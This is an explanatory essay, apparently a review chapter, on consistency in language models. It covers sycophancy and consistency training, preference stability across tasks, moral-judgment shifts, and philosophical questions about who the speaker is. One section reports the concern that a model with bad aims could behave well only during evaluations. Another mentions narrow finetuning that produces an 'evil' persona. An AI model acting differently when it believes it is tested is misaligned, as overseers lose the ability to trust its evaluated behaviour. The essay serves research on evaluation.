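If sycophancy is a failure of invariance, developers can try to train the invariance directly, which is called consistency training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which the model first answers a prompt without the user's opinion. Developers then train it to give the same answer when the prompt includes that opinion. They don't need to supply correct answers, so they can also use the method on questions the model gets wrong, but this trains the model to repeat its mistakes.

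Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead train on answers that the model gives *with* the opinion in view. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the clean prompt and scores each token of the answer. The training penalty for token yₜ is

δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | prompt with opinion, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

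Suppose the user writes "THE ANSWER IS C". If the student gives the token "C" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, δₜ is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes "C" less likely. If both give it the same probability, the penalty is zero.

Across three models, the new method reduced the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the older method. On three general benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b's scores fell by 15 to 35 points with the older method but stayed within about seven points of their original values with the new one.

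In Bayesian terms, the teacher's answer reflects the probability before the user spoke, so training the student to match it teaches the student to give the user's words a likelihood ratio of 1. For a bare opinion this is a small error. In the MSG example, the model would stay at 0.30 instead of moving to 0.39. The error would be serious if the model treated the trial result the same way, because it would stay at 0.30 when it should move to 0.63. The opinions that Han and colleagues used in training and testing for sycophancy always favoured a wrong answer, so a model that gave no weight to anything users told it would get an excellent score.

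Ma and colleagues provide direct evidence of this risk, using a different training method that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when it saw a reference note. Three of their four models showed some such trade-off on three of the four datasets. The training made the fourth, Qwen3-8B, give in more often on every dataset.

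Milder remedies have similar side effects. Shapira and colleagues found that system prompts warning only against deferring to the user also made models less willing to follow reliable sources. When they deleted a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, scores on standard benchmarks held up, but the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. This suggests that following an opinion and following evidence depend partly on the same mechanisms.

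The trade-off can be avoided even though the two behaviors share mechanisms. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure made it give in 41.9 points less often and correct its mistakes 9.6 points more often. When Ma and colleagues trained on both goals together, both improved in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Their training data included both good and bad reasons to change an answer, so a model couldn't succeed by always ignoring the user or always giving in.

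## Whether the task, audience and moral case were the same

A model can have the same information in two sessions but different tasks, such as answering a survey in one and drafting a Reddit post in the other. The task should not change the model's answer about the capital of Australia. It is harder to say whether it should affect a choice between two things that people value, such as saving a forest and creating jobs. Some researchers treat such choices as evidence of the model's own values. If they are right, the choices should be much the same across tasks.

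### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in detail in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of short statements from a list of 500 possible events, such as the model receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They estimated the probability that a model picks one event over the other by asking about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.

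They then looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce these probabilities. In the Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, every outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ. Each time the question comes up, it is as if the model drew a value for each outcome from a bell curve with that average and spread, then picked the outcome with the higher value. This gives

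P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two averages are equal, the result is 50%. If x is ahead by one unit and the square root is also 1, x wins 84% of the time, and with a lead of two units it wins 98% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

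Utilities can't fit a model's preferences well if it firmly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues found that these cycles became rarer as models got larger, with a probability below 1% in the largest, and that the fit improved too. They also tested gambles. An even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility halfway between those of its two outcomes, and larger models came closer to this. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

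Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted numbers to calculate exchange rates between goods. For each good, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity, and then looked for quantities of two goods with equal utility. By this method, one Japanese life had about the same utility for GPT-4o as ten American lives. They add that the model's answers may contradict any such preference when it is asked directly.

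"Utility Engineering" tested robustness by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the question, relabelling the options and putting unrelated software logs in front. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. But the model is answering a survey in every version, so the checks can't show whether it would make the same choices in the middle of another task. Averaging over the two option orders also hides some instability, because a model that always answers "A" gets a probability of 50% for every pair, just as an indifferent model would.

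### Choices made during another task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the deployment context, the larger task within which the model answers. In four versions, they told the model before each question that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and after the options they told it to reason within that task. A fifth, "neutral" version had neither instruction. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing, but the broad patterns were the same when they had to answer with a single token.

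In the first experiment, five models chose which of two countries has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people, a more interesting culture, more democracy or a higher life expectancy. Fifteen countries make 105 pairs. With six questions, five contexts, both option orders and 20 repeats, each model made 126,000 choices. The second experiment applied a version of Mazeika and colleagues' method to 50 outcomes. It added 122,500 choices per model, for a total of over 1.2 million across the five models.

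For each model and each country question, the researchers compared all ten pairs of contexts and tested whether the choices differed by more than chance would explain. They left out the roughly 20% of choices that changed with the order of the options. Llama-3.3-70B showed significant differences in 22 of its 60 comparisons, or 37%, which was also the average for all five models. For the same model, rewording the question produced significant differences in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%). Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, did so in 8 of 150 (5%).

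A test with the usual 5% threshold comes out significant about one time in twenty even if nothing has an effect, so the temperature result is no more than chance would produce. The paraphrase result rests on only three significant comparisons, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%. The effect of context still stands out from both. But these percentages measure how often the researchers could detect a difference, not how large it was.

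The second experiment better shows how large the changes were. Rankings of the 50 outcomes in different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, where 1 means an identical order. The broad order stayed the same, with saving lives above receiving money, which was above being in debt. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the ratios between utilities changed considerably. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the largest ratio in any context by the smallest. The median result, averaged over the five models, was 2.47.

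The ratio between two utilities can change a lot without changing their ranking. Suppose A has a utility of 2 and B has 1 in a news article, while A has 2.2 and B has 0.5 in a Reddit post. A ranks above B both times, but the ratio rises 2.2-fold, from 2 to 4.4.

| Model | Country comparisons with a significant difference | Outcomes that changed rank | Median change in utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
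| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 60 | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 60 | 60% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 of 60 | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 70% | 3.68-fold |

The last column needs some care because the largest of five noisy ratios exceeds the smallest even if context has no effect. The right comparison would be with five repeats of one context. Trhlik and colleagues define the utility of no change as zero, and ratios become very unstable when one of the utilities is near zero. A ratio of utilities also differs from the exchange rate that Mazeika and colleagues computed, which is a ratio of quantities. On their logarithmic curves, twice the utility doesn't mean twice as many lives. The changes in rank are good evidence that the fitted values depend on the task, but they don't show that a model would trade 2.47 times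 as many lives in one context as in another.

Some of the changes in rank would matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. An evaluator who used only the neutral prompt would have missed this.

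### Whether the model's judgement has changed

A model that picks Brazil for "better vibes" in a Reddit post and Switzerland in a news article may only have worked out which country would suit each piece, so it hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

Philosophers and linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the question that people in a conversation are trying to settle. Sterken and Kirkpatrick's *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* gives the example of people deciding where to have dinner. If one of them says "My knee is hurting", the others will understand this as a request to eat somewhere close by. In the experiments on deployment context, the written question stays the same, but the task may change the question under discussion from "Which country has better vibes?" to "Which country should this post choose?", and different answers to those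 two questions don't conflict.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its guesses about what the user expects. They say their conclusion holds whatever the cause. They are right about the practical point, since a safety result from a survey prompt may fail to predict choices in a news article either way. But the cause matters for deciding whether the model is inconsistent. If it is only guessing what suits Reddit, the survey might still measure its own judgement, assuming it has one.

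This excuse works less well for the more factual questions. A country's life expectancy is the same in a news article and a Reddit post, but 31% of the comparisons on democracy and life expectancy showed a significant difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 of 20 comparisons did. Some of these changes probably involve nearly tied countries, such as Japan and Switzerland on life expectancy, where the model may be guessing. They still count as instability, because the task gives no reason for a different answer.

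A tester could separate the explanations by asking the model, within each task, which option to choose in the post and which option it judges better apart from the post. If only the first answer varies with the task, the model is adapting its writing. If the second varies too, its stated judgement depends on the task, although the draft already in the context might be influencing that judgement.

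### Common ground and merged audiences

A change of task usually brings a change of audience. Sterken and Kirkpatrick use the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's term "common ground" for the information that people in a conversation all take for granted. Every assertion that the others accept adds to it. "We should go there" makes sense only if the common ground already contains a place that "there" could refer to.

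Different readers need different things spelled out. A chatbot writing for toxicologists can call MSG safe without mentioning dose, because those readers already assume that almost anything is harmful in a large enough amount. In a leaflet for parents, it might add a sentence about quantity, though its assessment is the same.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick also discuss context collapse, which happens when audiences that a speaker normally addresses separately merge into one. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael used different rhetoric with Black and white audiences. Once radio and television broadcast his speeches, he could no longer address them separately, and he settled on the style he used with Black audiences.

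A consistency test deliberately gives one judge two answers written for different audiences. The judge belongs to neither audience and may mistake a difference in emphasis for a change of mind, so the judge should see the task and audience along with each answer. A speaker can tailor emphasis, stressing jobs to one audience and clean air to another, but cannot tell one that the factory will close and the other that it will stay open. Putting both answers into a single reply, as with the two answers about the server crash, would expose that kind of contradiction.

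Contexts can also merge within a session. Sterken and Kirkpatrick point out that a language model processes a conversation as one long string of tokens, so it may mix up threads that a person would keep apart, such as a question about a software bug and a later one about billing. They recommend that models keep the common ground of different conversations separate, ask about the intended audience when it is unclear, and let users check how the model has interpreted the context. That last feature would also help testers. If a model describes the task differently in two sessions, a variable that was supposed to be fixed has probably changed.

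### Prompts with no stated task

These problems remain when a tester states no task or audience, because the model then has to infer both from the prompt. A bare question with two options and an instruction to answer "A" or "B" resembles a questionnaire or an exam.

The results for the neutral prompt support this, because they often don't fall in the middle of the other contexts, where we might expect them if the prompt had no influence of its own. All five models ranked countries of the Global North higher under the neutral prompt than on average across contexts, and ranked countries of the Global South higher in the video script. On the subjective questions, the gap between the two groups moved by an average of 1.9 places in a ranking of 15.

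Kerche and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to choose between places in 20.3 million pairwise questions, and concluded that favouring the Global North is a built-in feature of generative AI. Trhlik and colleagues' later results suggest that audits with bare prompts get answers near the pro-North end of a model's range. On the subjective questions, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the Global South overall.

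In the utility experiment, the neutral prompt produced rankings further from the rest than any other context except the Reddit post. Under the neutral prompt, models wrote formal, essay-like reasoning and hedged more than in any other context. They usually reached a verdict in the last third of the text, compared with around the midpoint in news articles.

A result from a neutral prompt therefore describes how a model answers questionnaires. That is worth knowing if people will use the model to answer questionnaires, but it isn't an average over other uses. A tester who wants an average could weight the results from several contexts by how common each context is in practice, and also report how much the results vary.

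The differences may be smaller in ordinary writing than in forced choices. Trhlik and colleagues also had nine models write free-form texts in the five contexts and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking on each trait changed with the context, but the typical difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

### Improving one of the options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) keep the survey format but change the options. They note a philosophical objection to Mazeika and colleagues' method, that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy and proves little unless the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it instead prefers B to the improved version, but still prefers the improved version to A, its preferences form a cycle.

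The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most worth choosing. A ladder about religious freedom might run from a slight easing of restrictions to full legal protection. They compared each version with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. A ladder passed against a fixed statement if the model never became less likely to choose the ladder's version from one step to the next.

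On average, 59.5% of these tests passed across 16 combinations of model and reasoning mode. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a model with no assistant training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which version was better.

A model passes a test only if it gets all six steps right, so the 59.5% pass rate makes the models look less consistent than they were. A model that got each step right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 61% of its tests. The models' choices mostly followed the ladders. The best-fitting curve that never reversed direction accounted for about 93% of the variation in how often they chose each version.

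The test is also lenient in one respect, because a model fails only when its curve falls. A model that rejected a statement every time, however much the researchers improved it, would pass. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its curves were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of tests with a significant trend (58%). Part of its high score may come from not responding to the improvements.

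Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 whether reasoning was on or off. Turning reasoning on helped more, raising the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. The evidence from other families is weaker, since Opus 4.6 gained four points, Nemotron-3-Super gained two, and GLM-4.5 lost nine.

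Models did best on the ladders about life and species, whereas human life and animals were among the most task-dependent subjects in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment. These findings are compatible because the steps of a ladder are deliberately further apart than some of the outcomes in that experiment. Those outcomes included averting one death in each of seven regions, which an even-handed model would value almost equally, so a slight shift could reorder them.

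### Which moral differences count

People generally expect a moral adviser to treat like cases alike. If a model allows a lie in one case and forbids it in another, some difference between the cases should justify the different verdicts. A tester who varies a moral case therefore has to decide which changes could justify a different verdict.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied three kinds of change in 22 models. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, with details such as "terrified screams", and a third replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as "your family". The measure was

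shift = P(rule-breaking action | changed case) − P(rule-breaking action | original case)

Each probability combined three question formats, two option orders and ten repeats, which reduced the influence of wording and chance. Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect and changing the relationship had the smallest. Models that followed the rules more strictly in the original cases shifted about as much as the others.

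Some of these shifts are easier to justify than others. Spelling out a benefit gives a reason for a different verdict only if the original left the benefit in doubt. Sauter and Schirmer tried to keep the outcomes the same, so ideally spelling it out would have had little effect. Vivid detail is harder to defend as a reason, because the hostages are in the same danger whether or not the text mentions screams, although the screams could suggest that they are suffering more.

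Whether an AI system's answer should change when a family member replaces a stranger depends on the moral theory. Many people think we have special duties to our relatives, while a strictly impartial utilitarian would say that a stranger's life counts just as much. A tester who either faults the change or requires it has taken a side in that disagreement.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each. People's answers shifted most when the relationship changed (12.2 points), less when suffering was described vividly (10.5), and least when benefits were stated (8.3), which is the reverse of the models' average order. A model's advice may therefore change when its users don't expect it to. This difference doesn't make the models wrong, since people may be mistaken to let vivid descriptions sway them.

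A model's agreement with people on the original cases poorly predicted how closely its shifts matched theirs. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the human verdicts on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts correlated with the human ones at 0.52 for stated benefits and 0.61 for vivid suffering. With 20 dilemmas, any correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so most finer comparisons between models are unreliable.

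### Fixing the moral theory

If a difference matters under one moral theory but not another, a tester can tell the model which theory to use. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) did this in *Incoherent by Design?* with three fairly small models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The theories were deontology, which judges actions by moral rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being; and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do.

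For each scenario and theory, the researchers asked three versions of the question. AI agents and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The researchers checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the scenario and theory.

These rates are rough because each scenario's three answers make only three pairs, so one more contradiction raises its rate by about 33 percentage points. The versions of the question also reflected "slightly different moral tensions", so some may have been different moral cases.

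Naming a moral theory doesn't settle the verdict either. A deontologist who has a duty to be honest and a duty to protect a friend still needs to know which comes first. A utilitarian needs to know how likely the harm is, and if the prompt leaves this out, the model may assume a different likelihood each time. Translating the answers into logic also requires judgement. "Lying is forbidden" contradicts "Lying is permitted if it saves a life" if the first has no exceptions, but not if it only expresses a general rule. Asking the model to state its assumptions along with its verdict would make many of these cases easier to judge.

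### Whether moral consistency is the right aim

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, inconsistency is sometimes justified and even desirable. They hold that other reasons can override the norm of consistency, provided that those reasons are recognizably moral or contextual and the model makes them transparent. They consider recent benchmarks misguided, and possibly counterproductive, for ignoring this.

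Part of the disagreement is about words, because verdicts don't contradict each other when they differ due to a relevant difference between the cases. For a harder case, suppose a model's answer on Monday is that breaking a promise is always wrong, and on Friday a user describes a promise that can't be kept without someone dying. Allowing the user to break it contradicts Monday's principle, but sticking to the principle would be worse. The best reply is probably that the principle was too strict.

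Pres and colleagues make the case for training models to be consistent. (Itamar Pres is also one of the authors of the paper with Stenseke.) They point out that developers usually train and grade answers one at a time, while faults such as sycophancy may be visible only when someone compares several answers. One of their proposals is to choose the weights θ that maximize

L(θ) + λ E[φ]

Here L rewards good individual answers, E[φ] is the average consistency score, and λ determines how much consistency counts. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by, for example, answering "It depends" to every dilemma. Pres and colleagues say they don't want perfectly consistent models.

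The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and they differ mostly on how much weight consistency deserves on moral questions. Queloz (2025) discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a web that lies don't fit into. If so, a model that removes contradictions from its beliefs should tend to get closer to the truth. Queloz doubts that moral and other normative matters are as systematic as facts. If they aren't, training a model to follow one tidy set of principles could make it ignore something that matters, such as loyalty to a friend when it conflicts with fairness.

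The requirement of transparency gives testers a stated reason to check, but that reason may be a rationalization. Pres and colleagues warn that plausible explanations easily persuade people, and Tennant and colleagues found that a user's opinion changed both the verdicts and the reasons in models' answers. A better check is to use the stated reason to predict another answer. If a model's stated reason for allowing the killing is that the hostages were family, the tester can make them strangers again and see whether the verdict changes back, then try the same reason in a different dilemma. Pres and colleagues describe a similar method for checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

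### Settings that look like a test

A model's choices can also depend on who is asking. Trhlik and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model. Anthropic reported that the model's preferences between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. The test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare.

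Changes like these can affect how much a conversation looks like a test. A bare choice between saving a child and preserving a model's weights looks like a test, while a request for help with a Reddit post looks more like ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it seems to be tested, this could explain part of the difference between its answers to the neutral prompt and its answers to the others.

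Expecting to be graded gives a model no reason to change its answer about whether MSG is safe or which of two policies is fairer. Actions are less simple, because a model that believes a scenario is fictional may reasonably think nobody will get hurt. If it is wrong, it has misjudged its situation rather than contradicted itself.

Pres and colleagues consider the objection that training for consistency could make this problem worse. To be consistent across very different settings, a model might develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize that it is the system being evaluated. A model with bad aims could then behave well only during evaluations. Pres and colleagues reply that models that describe their own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee, and that deception becomes harder to keep up as the range of settings grows. They still want developers to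 keep testing for deception and for awareness of being tested.

Their reply depends on including some settings that don't look like tests. If every comparison is between two obvious evaluations, a model that behaves differently in evaluations and in real use can score perfectly. To catch this, a tester needs pairs of prompts with the same question and information, one that looks like an evaluation and one modelled closely on real use.

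## Whether one speaker stands behind both answers

If one doctor tells a patient that MSG is safe and a colleague tells another patient that it is harmful, at least one of them is wrong, but neither is inconsistent. A doctor who made both claims would be inconsistent. Likewise, two contradictory chatbot replies show inconsistency only if the same speaker gave both, and it isn't obvious what the speaker is.

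Suppose a company's chatbot, running on the same weights and system prompt, tells one user that MSG is safe and another, in a separate session, that it is harmful. The speaker could be the weights, the company's product, the character the company has given the chatbot, or the individual session.

### What a user is talking to

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it has a mind. A tester can therefore ask whether a single thing quasi-believes both that MSG is safe and that MSG is harmful, without first deciding whether chatbots think.

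Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists five things Chalmers looks for in a candidate speaker. It should actually process the messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires the theory attributes to it, and form a single system.

The weights fit this list poorly. Chalmers objects that a model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere, and that it stays the same during a conversation while its running copies change. It also behaves very differently in different contexts. If the weights were the speaker, the two MSG replies would be inconsistent, but so would two opposing debate speeches, unless we could say which outputs expressed the speaker's views.

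Treating the hardware as the speaker works no better. A company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor may handle several people's conversations at once. Whether the MSG replies had the same speaker would then depend on which machines were free.

Chalmers prefers to tie the speaker to the conversation. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. Some products switch models partway through, for example by sending harder questions to a reasoning model, so Chalmers links the successive instances into a "thread", in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread even when the model changes. If a user asks about MSG twice in one conversation and a different model gives a conflicting answer the second time, the thread view holds that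 one speaker has contradicted itself, while the virtual-instance view holds that two speakers have disagreed. On both views, replies in separate sessions come from different speakers, so our original pair isn't inconsistent.

In a comment on the pauldfr blog, the philosopher Simon Goldstein similarly argues that each conversation is roughly its own agent, so looking for a single set of beliefs for the whole model is a mistake.

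Using coherence to identify the speaker risks circularity. If we respond to each contradiction by dividing the system into smaller speakers, we will never find an inconsistent one. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman guard against this by looking for things whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs, without dividing the system too finely. This leaves open how fine is too fine, so a tester should choose the speaker before looking at the answers.

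Jonathan Birch doesn't count even a single session as a lasting speaker. On his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next, and that is too little for a single subject to persist. If he is right, a chatbot that reverses itself within one conversation isn't inconsistent either, because no single subject gave both answers.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer. As a transformer processes each token, it stores vectors that later tokens can draw on. Llama 3 70B stores eight sets of these vectors in each of its 80 layers, so a prediction with 100 earlier positions uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers. The model therefore does far more with earlier text than reread the words. But the stored vectors are computed from the transcript and the weights, so pasting the transcript into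 a new session with the same model would recreate them, apart from rounding. Birch could therefore say that they add nothing to the two links he already accepts.

### Characters and products

Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the beliefs belong to the character, by which they mean a person-like thing that the model simulates and that at least appears to have stable dispositions. On their view, a character can continue through a conversation even if several running copies of the model take turns producing it.

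Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates for the speaker, a persona within one conversation and a persona of the model as a whole, partly because of experiments on what happens inside models. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can push it into a broadly "evil" persona that also appears in unrelated conversations, and researchers have found directions in a model's internal vector space that correspond to such dispositions. If the company's assistant is a persona of the model as a whole, it gave both MSG replies and is inconsistent, but if each conversation has its own persona, the replies came from two speakers.

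The product probably isn't a mind, but something can make commitments without having a single mind. If two branches of a bank quote different fees for the same account, the customer can reasonably complain that the bank contradicted itself, even though different clerks gave the quotes. A company that offers a chatbot under one name as a source of answers seems to be in much the same position.

For each candidate, the table shows whether the two MSG replies count as inconsistent if that candidate is the speaker and endorses what it is taken to have said. In the last column, two companies use the same model but give it different characters.

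| Speaker | Both replies in one session | Two sessions of one product | Two companies' products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product | Yes | Yes | No |
| Character of the model as a whole | Yes | Yes | No |
| Character within one conversation | Yes, if it doesn't change | No | No |
| Session, as a thread | Yes | No | No |
| Session, as a virtual instance | Yes, if the model doesn't change | No | No |

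Different rows may suit different purposes. A philosopher asking which systems have interests may need the session or the character, while a company deciding whether its customers can rely on its chatbot should compare answers across the whole product.

### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, doubt that a chatbot literally has beliefs and describe it as playing a part. The opening instructions sketch a character, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. They compare the model to an improvising actor because it doesn't settle on one fully specified character in advance. At each point, many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new token rules some out.

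In a game of twenty questions, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot may say it was an orange. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say a tennis ball.

The replies "I was thinking of an orange" and "I was thinking of a tennis ball" both fit all the previous answers, but they contradict each other, and both are false because the chatbot never chose an object. Shanahan and colleagues note that it could choose one by recording it in a hidden monologue. The two replies continue the same conversation on separate branches, and neither branch contains the other reply. A thread can therefore split, and someone who treats threads as speakers has to decide whether the branches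 are still one speaker.

On the role-play account, the model plays a different character in each of the two MSG replies. The most plausible continuation was an assistant who thinks MSG is safe in one case and an assistant who thinks it is harmful in the other. The characters' opinions conflict, but the model itself has none. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can neither deliberately deceive a user nor assert a falsehood in good faith.

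They wrote mainly about base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Developers now work hard to train one particular character, and Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer view that models by default predict what this character would do. If a company trains and advertises one helpful assistant, it can't explain away opposite answers about MSG by saying that two characters gave them. Either the assistant contradicted itself, or the company failed to produce the single assistant it promised.

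### Whether a model asserts anything

A more radical objection is that the MSG replies don't contradict each other because neither means anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is and assumes she means the equipment. What she said still seems false, so her intention matters even when her listeners would all interpret her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention also settles which group someone is being compared with when the speaker calls them "tall".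 They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous, since any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages and something has to determine which one the speaker is using.

This has less effect on consistency tests than it might seem, because testers have intentions. If a tester asks "Is MSG safe to eat?" and the chatbot says "Yes", the tester's question fixes what "yes" is an answer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside outputs that rely on a user's prompt in this way when they discuss "tall". Their general argument would still apply to "yes", but in practice there is little doubt about how to interpret the answer.

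Grindrod (2024) rejects the conclusion more directly in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand hasn't used the words meaningfully. Grindrod argues that a language model differs because its outputs depend on a language that people were already using, and that this can give the outputs meaning even if the model has no meaningful mental states. Steffen Koch similarly argues that names in a model's output refer to whatever they refer to in the language it learned from. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial.

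If Grindrod is right, the MSG answers can contradict each other in the way that two unsigned notes can. But he leaves aside whether models perform speech acts such as asserting. A sentence can have a meaning without anyone asserting it, as when an actor says it on stage. His reply therefore supports the claim that the answers contradict each other, but doesn't establish that anything endorses them.

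### What is left without assertion

Users can be misled whether or not a model asserts anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs that are, strictly speaking, meaningless. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the outputs have meaning only within a kind of make-believe, and compares learning from them to learning from scientific instruments.

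If nothing endorses the chatbot's MSG replies, there is no inconsistency and nobody to take the wrong reply back, but the chatbot is still unreliable. A kitchen scale can be unreliable in the same way. If it shows 400 grams for a bag of flour and then 500 grams for the same bag, it hasn't broken a promise or changed its mind, but at least one reading is wrong, so the cook has reason not to trust it.

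Contradictions even give a minimum error rate. At most one answer in a contradictory pair is right. If a tester collects 100 separate pairs of answers and 20 of them are contradictory, at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the error rate is at least 10%. In general,

share of wrong answers ≥ ½ × share of contradictory pairs

The tester can count mismatched answers without knowing the right answers or deciding who the speaker is. The true error rate may be much higher than the mismatch rate, because two matching answers can both be wrong.

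### Earlier answers in the same session

The session matters in practice because a model can normally consider an earlier answer only if that answer is in its context. If a user says "But you told me the opposite yesterday" in a new session, the chatbot may be unable to check the claim.

In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) measured the effect of asking related questions together. They used six judgments from the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal about whether someone had filed a claim in time. One judgment involved two statutes, which made seven cases. For each case, they asked a model six questions: when the claim was filed, what the deadline was, what the last acceptable date was, whether the claim was in time, how many days late it was, and whether the claimant had complied with the deadline.

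The answers constrain one another. The deadline and the last acceptable date have to be the same, and

days late = filing date − deadline

The claim was in time if and only if the number of days from the deadline to its arrival is zero or less. If a model says the deadline was 3 March, the claim arrived on 10 March and it was five days late, at least one answer is wrong. The researchers can tell this without knowing the real dates.

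They asked the six questions either in separate calls, with no shared context, or in one request. The second column below counts only cases in which a program could read all six answers. The third column compares the model's verdict with the tribunal's on whether the claim was made in time, for cases in which the program could read a verdict.

| Model and method | Cases with a contradiction | Correct verdicts |
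|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, separate calls | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| gpt-5.4, one request | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B), separate calls | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B), one request | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate calls | 4 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one request | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

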